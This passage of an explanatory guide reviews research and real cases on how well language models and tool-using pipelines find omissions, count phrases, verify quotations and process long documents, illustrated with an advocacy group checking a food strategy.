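| List and check in one prompt | 37 | 12 | 75% | 25% |

The single prompt finds more flawed notes than the pipeline and costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact, which a person can then look up.

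Most of the improvement comes from the separate verdicts. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its pair score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When the model had to give a verdict on each fact in a similar list, the score was 0.79. The ordinary judge scored 0.67 when it could reason at length without a list.

Averaging the verdicts afterwards loses much of this gain. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. In one part of the test, flagging notes with any critical fact absent caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate. The group should therefore ask about each of its twelve promised topics separately and read all twelve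 answers, rather than rely on a summary such as "The strategy covers most of the promised topics."

### Where the list-then-check method fails

The method fails when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the document. The pipeline caught none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt caught 4. In 55 of the 61 cases of this kind that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a reader who went to the expected section would miss it, though it is debatable whether such a note is deficient when it still contains the fact. A strategy can have the same fault if it promises more school meals in the foreword but leaves them out of the action plan. The group would have to ask about the action plan on its own to catch this.

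The pipeline is also worse than an ordinary judge at noticing false statements. Its average coverage scored 0.66 on pairs with added or altered content, because a summary can contain an invented sentence and still include the true facts. A group that checks a summary for omissions needs a separate check for accuracy.

One objection is that the test favours the method, because Fox and colleagues built their flawed notes by listing the facts in a transcript and removing one, and the pipeline lists facts in the same way. They respond that a different fact-listing recipe, with its own prompts, reached a similar pair score (0.80). They also ran both versions on 261 real notes from a census of deployed scribes. A panel of checkers had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87, and in 34 of those it named the fact that the panel had confirmed was missing. This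 is good evidence that the method finds real omissions.

The pipeline flagged 22% of the real notes that the panel had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44%, compared with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2% in the constructed test. Some of the flags on real notes may be right, since real notes leave out many small things and the panel may have missed some. Anyone who sets up such a checker should still measure its false alarms on their own documents first.

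### Learning what matters from past summaries

The pipeline relies on a model to decide which facts are critical. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, November 2026) instead relies on what clinicians chose to include in the past. The paper's tool checks AI-written versions of the discharge summary section that describes the patient's hospital stay.

To build OmitEHR, researchers collected 5,000 past hospital stays, with 2.9 million sentences of notes, and used a language model to mark which sentences the clinician's own summary reflected. They then trained a smaller model on most of these stays to predict which sentences a clinician would include. For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the notes, takes the top 100 and asks a language model whether the AI-written summary covers each one. It reports the sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

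Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked reports for each of 25 stays, without knowing which tool had produced them. For comparison, they also reviewed ten reports per stay from a pipeline in which a language model judged importance.

| | OmitEHR | Language model judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| Reports that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |
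| Omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |

OmitEHR was also five to seven times cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents a summary. The test covered only 25 stays and used two reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. The clinicians often disagreed, and one did not confirm half of the omissions that the other did. Which omissions are important is partly a matter of opinion, even among specialists who read the same notes. The reviewers saw a short AI-written explanation with each report, which may have influenced them, and the test included no deliberately wrong reports to check how readily they agreed.

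These figures measure precision. Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because finding out would have meant reading about 580 sentences per stay. There is reason to expect many. In a test on the 750 stays from which the researchers drew these 25, the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those that the clinicians' summaries had reflected, and OmitEHR never checks sentences below the top 100. (Some of the rest may repeat facts that are already in the top 100.)

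Few advocacy groups have thousands of past summaries to learn from, but an organisation that has reviewed ten earlier strategies can still use the idea. It can list the topics it thought worth raising each time and check the new strategy for each of them. This would work better than asking a model what an ideal food strategy contains, because the list would reflect the organisation's own priorities.

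### Only a list that should be complete

Detecting omissions is even harder when there is no source to compare with. Suppose the strategy names pensioners, lone parents and students as the people most at risk of hunger. A reviewer can easily ask whether students belong on the list, but has to think of asylum seekers unprompted to ask whether they should be on it too.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured this difference with answer keys. Each key listed the English words that can express a given meaning, according to the lexical database WordNet. They made two faulty versions of each of 240 keys, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. They asked models to review the keys and say which words to remove or add.

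| Reviewer | Planted wrong words found | Planted gaps found | Words removed per intact key | Words added per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The smallest model found 71% of the wrong words, seven times the share of gaps it found. The 71% overstates its accuracy, since it also removed about two correct words from each intact key. The largest model found more of the gaps, but it also added more than five words to each intact key. Some of those additions may be correct, because WordNet omits some synonyms.

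To remove this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1, a commercial model from 2025, lists of 15 words with a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The answer key named the words that met the rule, so any missing word was definitely an error, and GPT-5.1 could find it by checking the 15 words. GPT-5.1 found 94% of the planted wrong words and 64% of the planted gaps. But it also proposed at least one removal for 64% of the intact keys and at least one addition for 54%. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues put its net detection at 30 points for wrong words and 9 points for gaps, and the 9 could be due to chance. The 9 points probably somewhat understate its ability to find gaps, because any added word counts as a false alarm but only the missing word counts as a find. Even so, GPT-5.1 was probably worse at finding gaps than at finding wrong words.

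Even a perfect reviewer would have some difficulty detecting omissions. A reviewer who asks only about words in the key gets the same answers whichever words are missing from it, so they can't identify the missing words. Knowing how long the list should be helps somewhat. If a ministry said it had identified four groups at risk and its strategy names three, the reviewer knows that one is missing, but not which.

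If each round of review only removes doubtful entries, the list becomes more precise, but no missing entries are added. An organisation that asks three models in turn to criticise its list of demands may therefore end up with a list that is easier to defend but no more complete.

Models are also better at judging individual entries than at producing a full list. In a double-letter test, Qwen2.5-72B scored an F1 of 77% when it judged words one at a time, but 48% when it had to list all the qualifying words. In a test that pooled ten attempts, the combined lists still contained at most 55% of the correct words, along with many wrong ones.

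Reasoning helped a great deal when a clear rule defined the list, as with the double letters. It raised GPT-5.1's F1 for listing from 67% to 98%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 88% to 96%. Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning on the synonyms, where no rule determines the answer. A question such as "Which groups at risk of hunger does the strategy overlook?" is closer to the synonym task than to the double-letter task.

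The two studies' results are consistent if listing facts from a document is much easier than listing them from general knowledge. In a check on consultations that Fox and colleagues had written, a model given the transcript recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had noted. (This excludes 3 of 30 lists that failed a quality check.) So the group should have a model draw up its checklist from the consultation paper rather than from general knowledge, because a person can then compare the list with the text.

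### Prompts that produce false absences

To prevent invented answers, people often tell a model to say so if the answer isn't in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the drawbacks of this instruction in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They planted made-up facts in condensed versions of Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a huge series of novels, and gave four models from 2025 a quiz of 30 questions. The models took each quiz once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction not to make anything up. The table shows the results when the text filled each model's context window.

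| Model (context window in tokens) | Planted facts found: plain prompt | Planted facts found: added instruction | Faithfulness: plain prompt | Faithfulness: added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini (272,000) | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (1 million) | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (175,000) | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (128,000) | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

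Faithfulness measures how well a model avoids inventing answers, and 100% means that it invented nothing. The instruction greatly improved ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness, but the model then missed 28 of every 100 facts in the text, up from 11. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute this to the model declining to answer. Averaged over all text lengths, the share of facts it found fell less, from 96% to 90%. The instruction made little difference to the other three models, so its effect has to be measured for each model. ONERULER's false "none" answers are another case of the same trade-off.

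A loss of this size would make a search for omissions unreliable. Suppose the group asks about 100 topics and the strategy covers 90 of them. If the model misses 28% of the covered topics, it will wrongly report about 25 of them as "not found". Even if it also reported all ten missing topics, only 10 of its about 35 "not found" reports would be right.

Models can miss facts even without any such instruction. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili clustered ten facts around the middle of a full-length text, ChatGPT-5-mini found none of them with the plain prompt. This was a single quiz, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

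The group can use its own document to test the model. Before asking which topics are missing, it can add to its list ten topics that staff have already found by reading the strategy, including some from the middle and some that the strategy describes in different words. If the model reports three of those ten as "not found", its other reports of missing topics are probably unreliable too, and someone should check each of them by hand.

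## Tests of pipelines that add search, code or copying constraints

A tool-augmented pipeline splits a task between ordinary software and a language model. Software can search every page, compare strings character by character and add up results accurately, but a search for "school meals" won't find "lunches for pupils". A model can suggest the second phrase and judge whether a passage fits a description. These pipelines score well above models that read the whole text unaided, though most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, OOLONG, which tests counting by category.

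### Counting "food security" step by step

The advocacy group wants to know how often the food strategy uses "food security", counting footnotes and tables but not page headers. The strategy is a PDF, and the count changes at almost every processing step.

| Step | What changes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the text page by page and search for "food security" in small letters | First result | 78 |
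| 2. Check that every page yielded text | Pages 288 to 290 are scanned images and came out blank. They hold a table with 3 mentions. | 81 |
| 3. Allow the phrase to run over the end of a line | 5 more | 86 |
| 4. Remove line-break hyphens | 4 more | 90 |
| 5. Ignore capitals | 14 more in the text, plus 40 page headers | 144 |
| 6. Print every match with its page, then remove the headers | 40 fewer | 104 |

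For step 2, the software prints the number of characters on each page. Most pages of the strategy have about 3,000, so a page with none stands out. Optical character recognition can then convert the scans to text, but it makes mistakes, so someone should look at those three pages.

Steps 3 and 5 depend on a search pattern written as a regular expression, a notation for describing a set of strings. The pattern is `\bfood\s+security\b`, with a setting that ignores capitalization. The `\b` marks the edge of a word, and `\s+` matches any run of spaces or line breaks.

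Deleting every hyphen at the end of a line in step 4 repairs "food secu-" / "rity", but it also turns "food-" / "security policy" into "foodsecurity policy", which the pattern misses. The software can avoid this by searching the text both with and without the hyphens and counting each occurrence once.

The printout in step 6 lists each match with a number, its page and a few words on either side. Forty of the matches are first lines of pages in chapter 6. The software then deletes any first line that repeats on several pages in a row. It keeps the chapter title because that is part of the text.

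The exact-match count is now finished, without a model doing any of the counting. The group may also want to know how many of the 104 matches are ordinary uses of the term and how many are names, such as "Food Security Council". It gives the model the 104 numbered lines and asks for one label per line: ordinary use, name, or unclear. Suppose the model labels 93 lines as ordinary uses, 8 as names and 3 as unclear. A person reads the three unclear lines and finds two ordinary uses and one name. Code then adds the 95 ordinary uses and 9 names and checks that they come to 104. If the model had returned only 103 labels, the group could use the numbering to find the skipped line.

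### Checking one quotation

The group's draft quotes the strategy as saying that "the ministry will fund soil testing for smallholders in every region". The software normalises both texts, searches for the whole string and finds nothing. The quotation could still be accurate, because exact searches for long strings fail easily. Nik Khah took twelve passages from novels, extended each from 6 to 40 words, and counted exact matches in a model's training text at every length. Most passages kept their count, but a minority lost most of their matches past 25 words, and one had none by the tenth word. So the group also searches for a piece of the quotation, "soil testing for smallholders", and finds it on pages 3 and 57.

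The next step is approximate matching. The software slides a window of the quotation's length through the text and, at each position, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. If d is the number of changes and L is the length of the longer string, the similarity is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{L}$$

The closest passage, on page 57, reads "the ministry may fund soil testing for smallholders in every region". Changing "will" to "may" takes four edits, and the quotation has 68 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/68, or 94%. A quotation with four punctuation errors would score the same. No similarity cut-off can separate the two cases, so the software should print both versions with the differing words marked for a person to judge.

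It should also print the next-closest matches. Page 3 reads "the ministry will fund soil testing for smallholders in three regions", so the draft has combined the firm promise on page 3 with the wide scope on the other page.

An exact match can still be a misquotation, so the text around it also needs checking. Nik Khah changed one word in each of twelve famous lines, intending to create lines that nobody had written, but two of the altered lines were in the training text. Similarly, a misquotation of chapter 4 might match a sentence in the summary of consultation responses, where the words are someone else's.

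### Why text search can't count a category

A program can find the phrase "food security" by searching for those exact words. Passages that deal with people's access to enough food may use many different words, so a search for them has to substitute for judging what each passage is about.

In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. They gave one agent a file of 1,772 pairs of sentences from OOLONG and asked which user had the most pairs of contradictory sentences. The agent wrote a program to classify the pairs rather than reading them. The program called a pair contradictory if the second sentence contained "no", "not" or "never". After looking at the results, the agent added patterns such as "only one" and "single", and then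 named a user.

Such patterns can miss contradictions and flag sentences that agree. "A man is asleep" and "A man is running" contradict each other, but neither contains a negative word. "The street is empty" and "There is no one in the street" agree, even though the second contains "no".

A search pattern can produce a plausible total from a bad list. Suppose two careful readers find 131 and 147 passages on access to food, and a search for "hunger", "food insecurity" and similar terms returns 140. That total falls between the readers' counts, but if only 100 of the 140 passages are about access, the search has included 40 wrong passages and missed at least 31 of the first reader's.

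In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a 32,000-token context window on transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens. Working alone, the model could not read a whole transcript, so it had to match strings or print selected parts. They instead let it launch sub-agents, copies of the model with their own context windows, and give each a section to read.

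### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a general version of this idea. Their system works as follows:

1. Software stores the document as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives the question, the length of the document and a short extract from its start.
2. The model writes code that looks at parts of the document or cuts it into pieces.
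3. That code can call another model on each piece, inside a loop, and store the replies.
4. The model sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints, then writes more code.
5. When the code has stored a final answer, the session returns it.

The main test used 50 OOLONG questions on texts of 131,000 tokens. GPT-5 called the smaller GPT-5-mini to read the pieces.

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
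|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole text | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Writes code, but can't call other models | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Writes code that calls models on the pieces | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 32.0 |

The setup in the second row is close to text search alone, and GPT-5 did worse with it than when it read the text directly. Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Coder fall back on keywords in this setting. When it could call other models, it had them read and label each line. GPT-5's gain therefore came from having models judge the pieces. Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so gaps of a few points may be chance.

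Qwen3-Coder did worse with extra levels of calls because it often made syntax errors in its code, and each added level gave it more chances to make them. The method helps mainly with long documents. GPT-5 did consistently better with it only on texts of more than about 16,000 tokens. The average cost per question was $0.43, against $0.14 for reading the text directly, because a few runs went badly and became expensive.

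### Coding agents and the June 2026 comparison

Cao and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 200 OOLONG questions, with texts that averaged 536,000 tokens. They gave their coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, only the question and the location of a text file. *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, a June 2026 paper from PricewaterhouseCoopers, used these results as its baseline and added its own on 199 questions. Its main agent writes a script that launches many sub-agents at once, each able to open files and run code as well as read. The sub-agents write their results to a shared file, and the script adds them up.

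| System | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a search index that returns ten passages | 45.5 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 reading everything | 59.2 | $1.42 |
| Recursive Language Model, GPT-5 | 64.4 | $0.92 |
| Coding agent, GPT-5 | 71.8 | $0.19 |
| Coding agent with sub-agents, GPT-5 | 81.4 | not reported |
| Coding agent with sub-agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | not reported |

The search index did worst, since ten passages of 300 words are less than 1% of the average text.

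The single coding agent beat the Recursive Language Model in this test, even though the agent relied on keyword patterns for some questions. Each OOLONG item has a date and a user number, which code can sort and total exactly. Policy documents don't have these fields, so the agent's advantage may be smaller on them.

Adding sub-agents raised the score by 9.6 points with the same model. The paper gives a range of 4.2 to 14.8 points for this gain, but the true uncertainty is wider because the range ignores how the earlier agent's score would vary from one set of questions to another. The paper also says in one place that every run launched sub-agents from a script, and in another that the main agent sometimes answered directly, so it is unclear how often the system worked as designed.

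Questions that ask for a number were harder than most. The GPT-5 version scored 69.3 on these 59 questions, compared with 87 to 89 on questions about labels, users and comparisons. Near misses earn partial credit, so at most 40 of the 59 answers can have been exactly right. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* attributes the lower score mainly to the scoring rule, which is strict about small errors, but small errors still matter to a group that prints totals.

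Scores at each length are noisier because each is based on about 15 questions. At 131,000 tokens, below the strategy's 192,000, the GPT-5 version scored 73 and the Claude version 88. At 262,000 tokens, above the strategy's 192,000, they scored 57 and 92.

Newer or different models can do well with very simple tools. In *SWE-Pruner Pro*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models on 280 OOLONG questions, with a command line as their only tool. Qwen3-Coder-Next answered 81.7% correctly and MiMo-V2-Flash 92.4%. The selection of questions and the scoring differ from those in the table, so these results don't show that MiMo-V2-Flash would beat the systems above. The researchers also tried shortening the text that the tools returned, to save tokens. LLMLingua2, a widely used method, lowered the two scores by 7.1 and 5.3 points, and most of the other methods lowered them slightly.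 For a complete count, it is therefore better to let the model see the full output of its searches.

Transcripts of real speech remain much harder. In Cao and colleagues' tests on OOLONG's game transcripts, GPT-5 scored 22.5 when it read the text and 33.7 as a coding agent. Claude Code reached 37.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword index. In one case, the agent had to find the last spell that a character cast in each episode. Its first script missed many spells, so it read the failures, found that the players used other names for the spells, and added those names. A script that searches a policy document needs the same kind of fix when the document describes one commitment in several ways.

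### Splitting a document without losing or doubling items

When a system divides a text, a cut can fall between "food" and "security", so that neither section contains the whole phrase. Overlapping the sections avoids this, but the system may then count an item twice. In the comparison above, when GPT-5 read everything, texts of more than 200,000 tokens were split into sections that overlapped by 50,000 tokens, and the model had to reconcile the separate answers.

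The small model that Sandlund trained assigns each sub-agent the items that start in its section, so every item belongs to exactly one sub-agent. If the last item runs past the end of the section, the sub-agent reads 200 more tokens at a time until the item is complete.

Models don't reliably divide up the work unless they have been trained to do it. GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models used Sandlund's sub-agents only occasionally, and sometimes passed on the original question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the text sensibly but launched so many sub-agents that it used up $300 on a test of 100 questions, and it still overcounted.

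One remedy is to have software, rather than the model, loop over the items. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a system in which the model prepares a list of items and writes one instruction, such as "label this passage". The software then sends each item to a model in a separate call, running 16 calls at a time. It checks that every reply has the required form, asks again if it does not, and marks the item as failed after a set number of attempts. The model then writes a short program to total the labels. In the developers' own tests with Claude Opus 4.6, this system beat Claude Code on OOLONG questions at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens.

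If the group uses a model to label 900 paragraphs of the strategy and 6 fail, it can use the list of failures to see which 6 a person has to read. A model that reads the whole text at once doesn't produce such a list.

### Systems that can only return source text

Several systems keep a model from changing the words of a quotation, either by having software copy the text or by limiting what the model can write.

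The simplest approach is extractive question answering, which replies only with passages from the source. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. A search finds passages that may be relevant, and a model then marks the words that answer the question. The best version of this model is small and can only label each token as part of the answer or not, so it cannot write new words.

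It can still mark the wrong words. The researchers compared its output with their own markings on 100 question-passage pairs. About 65% of the words it returned were ones they had marked, and it found 45% of the words they had marked, for an F1 of 53.6. The best large language model they tested scored 48.7. These figures come from only 20 questions, and the markings are partly subjective. For one question, the researchers marked a single 92-character sentence in a passage of about 4,700 characters, and three quarters of another passage.

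Extractive systems may also return text from passages that contain nothing relevant. In this test, 53 of the 100 passages were irrelevant to the question. Mistral Small, when told to select generously, returned no text for only 35 passages, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. If asked what the strategy says about allotments, such a system might accurately copy the sentence on "the allotment of funds to regions", which uses the word in a different sense.

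Constrained decoding lets a model write freely but controls the tokens inside a quotation. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed their version with aircraft maintenance in mind, where a mechanic has to follow the exact wording of a manual. When the model writes an opening bracket, the software looks up which tokens could come next in an unbroken copy of the source. Call this set F. The model gives every possible next token v a score l(v), and the software changes the scores to

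$$l'(v) = \begin{cases} l(v) & \text{if } v \in F \text{ or } v = \text{"]"} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model can't choose a token whose score is minus infinity. Suppose it has written "[the ministry" and only "may" and "of" follow "the ministry" in the source. It can then write "may" or "of" or close the bracket, but it can't write "will".

In tests on three small open-weight models, 98% to 100% of quotations were verbatim with the constraint, depending on the model and the set of questions, compared with 37% to 96% when the same models quoted freely. The remaining failures seem to occur when the model produces the bracket and the next letter as a single token, such as "[S", which the software doesn't recognise as the start of a quotation.

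The copying constraint doesn't help the model find the right passage. On questions about aviation and space, the quoted parts contained the correct answer 80–89% of the time when the model received only the relevant passage. With four other passages added, the range fell to 75–87%, although at least 98% of the quotations were verbatim. Answers also took more than four seconds instead of under one. The passages averaged only 166 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about 300-page documents. Chatbot users can't apply the method because it requires control over the model's choice of each token.

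The copying constraint also does not ensure that a quotation is fair. If a strategy says a ministry "may fund soil testing for smallholders in every region", the model could write "The ministry will [fund soil testing for smallholders in every region]". The bracketed words are copied exactly, but the model has replaced "may" with "will" just before them.

In a third design, the model returns a pointer, such as a position in the text, and software prints the text it points to. In the same tests, DistilBERT, an older model that predicts only where an answer starts and ends, produced verbatim text at least 98.8% of the time. On the aviation questions, it marked exactly the expected words 66% of the time when given one passage and 54% when given five.

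An advocacy group can build a pointer system with an ordinary chatbot. A short program numbers every sentence in the strategy, and the group asks the model for the numbers of those that commit the government to soil testing. The program then prints those sentences with their page numbers and the sentences on either side, which show whether the quotation leaves out a condition or reports someone else's view. If the model returns a wrong number, the program prints a real but irrelevant sentence, which a reader will usually notice.

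### When to trust an exact count or a zero

A search can't find text that isn't in the collection. The conversion software that Recski and colleagues used replaced figures and some formulas with a note that content was missing. It also failed on 92 papers, which they left out without investigating the cause. Another 5,000 or so papers were never in the collection because outside publishers hold them. A user whose search finds nothing wouldn't see these gaps. For a single strategy, the group can compare the number of pages searched with the number in the PDF and look at any page that has a chart or a scan.

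PDF text can also look right but contain the wrong characters. Some files store the letters "fi" as a single symbol, so a search for "benefit" finds nothing on a page that shows the word. Normalisation should convert such symbols to ordinary letters.

The search pattern may also be wrong. Before searching, the group can find a few difficult mentions by eye, such as one that runs over a line, one in a table and one in a footnote. If the search misses any of them, the pattern or the extracted text needs fixing. To catch false matches, someone can read the printed matches, or a random sample if there are thousands. The group found the 40 page headers this way.

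Length limits are harder to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model receives only the start of a long printout. If its code prints all 104 matches but the model receives only the first 40, it may describe those 40 as the full set. The code should therefore calculate the total and print it on the first line, followed by the page of the last match. If the last match is on page 171 of a 300-page document, the software may have read only part of the file.

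A failed search can also be reported as a count of zero. A pattern with a missing bracket causes an error, and a script that ignores errors will print 0. Nik Khah's check with a known phrase catches this if the phrase goes through the same code as the real search. A phrase from the last page also shows that the text wasn't cut off before that point.

A correct count of zero shows only that the exact string is absent. Ehrlich and Blackman point out that exact search requires the user to know the wording in advance. So the group asks the model for every phrase a government might use for school meals, and it suggests fifteen, including "canteen", "free lunches" and "pupils". The software searches for each and prints the counts. "School meals" returns 0 and "pupils" returns 9, including one in the promise of "lunches for pupils" on page 231. For allotments, the only match among all the suggested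 phrases is the one about the allotment of funds. The group can then report that the strategy doesn't mention allotments, and publish the list of phrases so that critics can suggest any it missed.

Finally, the model may not use the tool at all. Even in systems built around sub-agents, the main agent sometimes answers without launching any, and *Recursive Agent Harnesses* found that this happened mostly with longer texts. Adding a tool can also lead a model to use a better one less. On a test of web research, Cao and colleagues found that coding agents with only basic commands ran about 15 searches of their own per question. Adding a ready-made search index reduced this to 8 to 10, and accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84% with one index and 78.5% with another.

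The group can guard against this by asking the chatbot for the code it ran and a numbered list of matches. If the chatbot replies "104" and can show neither, the figure may be the model's own estimate, and the group should run the search themselves before printing it.

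## Audits and documents in practice

In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer, usually because they planted it. People who use a model on a real document rarely know the answer, so they learn of an error only if someone asks the question twice, knows the subject well or goes back to the source.

### Counting: how many courses discuss feminism

In autumn 2025 the Texas A&M University System, which has 12 universities, promised to audit all its courses after a political row over a lesson on gender identity. A professor and a university president had lost their jobs because of the row. Staff were testing an AI tool for the audit that used OpenAI services. According to internal emails obtained by the Texas Tribune, Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, asked the tool how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism and got a different number each time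 she slightly changed the wording.

Castillo suggested to colleagues that the tool was learning from her earlier questions or that the requests needed fine-tuning, and both are possible. Within one conversation, a model's input includes its earlier answers, which may influence the next one. The new wording may also have changed the question. "How many courses discuss feminism?" asks for a count of courses in a category, and a course that spends one week on women's suffrage might count under "discuss" but not "focus on". Or the model may have missed different courses each time, which would change the total even with the same wording.

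Castillo could have told these apart by asking for the list of courses behind each number. Suppose one wording returned 31 courses and another 44. If all 31 were among the 44, the second wording probably had a wider meaning. If the lists shared only 20 courses, staff would have to check the 35 that appeared on just one list before they could trust either total. The Tribune's account includes neither the numbers nor the name of the model, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the answers were or which was closest.

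The case is still good evidence that an official could not get a consistent figure for an ordinary question, and she noticed only because she asked more than once. Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, replied that the tool had "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training could reduce but probably not remove. The university system told the Tribune that it was still testing whether its prompts gave repeatable results, and that people would make all the decisions. It planned for about 20 employees to run hundreds of queries each semester but did not release its search terms, so a professor whose course the tool flags can't repeat the search.

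Even a correct count of terms in syllabi and course descriptions can miss topics that students are taught. T. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in education at Baylor University, pointed out that a syllabus may not mention what a teacher covers in class.

### Truncation: contracts judged on their first pages

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote an AI tool to review them. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged.

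The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. With the same limit, the model would receive little more than the first three pages of the advocacy group's 300-page food strategy.

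The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Truncation was one reason, but in a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the model also sometimes had an outdated version of a contract or picked an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were already in a public database. Ordinary software could also have exposed the mistake by listing the most common values, since 1,100 contracts at exactly $34 million would total about $37 billion.

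The model also treated missing information as a reason to cancel. For one contract it marked every field "not found" and still called the contract munchable, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The right answer was "unknown", regardless of why the fields were empty. Like the small models that Min and colleagues tested, the model treated information missing from the text it had read as if it did not exist.

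According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the reporters found the errors by looking up individual contracts on public websites and talking to people who knew what the contracts did. Lavingia acknowledged the tool made mistakes and blamed a lack of time and the older model the VA already had under contract. He said VA staff had later corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended "without human review". The VA said its employees reviewed each decision several times.

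ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, but it is unclear whether the tool was the reason or how thorough the human review was. VA staff described having a few hours, or 255 characters, to defend a contract, but these accounts predate Lavingia's tool.

The case is weak evidence of how well a model reads contracts, because this one never received the full text of a long contract. A newer model could take in the full text, but it would still have had to apply the vague instructions that led the tool to flag the VA's internet service because it was not direct patient care. ProPublica also didn't estimate what share of the 2,000 flags was wrong, so the case provides examples of errors but no error rate.

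### A faulty instrument: from 17.0% to 0.14%

An audit can also go wrong before any model reads the text. In November 2026 H. Kemal İlter, a researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, withdrew a claim from January that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no traceable work. İlter had taken the figure as evidence that invented references were widespread, but re-examined the data after a reader asked how it fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures.

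The corrected paper, İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, traces most of the error to the way the first audit read PDFs. Many references include a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication. When the extraction software dropped the space after a DOI, the search pattern captured the code together with the text that followed it. The combined string led nowhere, so the audit classed a genuine reference as a "phantom". İlter later traced all 939 phantoms:

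| What the "phantom" was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work, which software could confirm | 652 |
| No matching reference in the paper, probably a piece of a table or caption | 208 |
| A real work with a faulty identifier, a web page or similar source, or a reference nobody could check | 42 |
| A reference that needed checking by hand, and was not fabricated | 37 |

None of the 939 was a fabricated reference. The first audit also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained a third of all the references.

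For the second audit, İlter extracted 9,281 references from the papers' source files, of which 9,012 were scholarly works that the audit could check. Software confirmed most of them, and İlter reviewed 326 doubtful ones. Thirteen of the 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated, with a margin of error from 0.08% to 0.25%. The first audit had caught none of the 13, so its precision and recall for fabricated references were both zero. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

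The 13 fabricated references are hard to detect because most of them mix real and invented details. One cites a real paper, Self-Refine, with its correct identifier but with invented authors and an altered title, so a check of the identifier alone would confirm it. The software classed five of the 13 as suspected fabrications. The other eight resembled real titles closely enough to be classed as partial matches, and İlter found them by reading the entries.

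The new figure has its own weaknesses. An AI assistant helped prepare the verdicts, no second person checked them independently, and 280 of the 326 rested on the database record and general knowledge rather than a separate search. The audit checked only whether each cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim. It also doesn't show that a language model wrote the 13 references, although the repeated invented co-authors make ordinary mistakes a less likely explanation. These weaknesses could change the rate somewhat, but not enough to return it to 17%.

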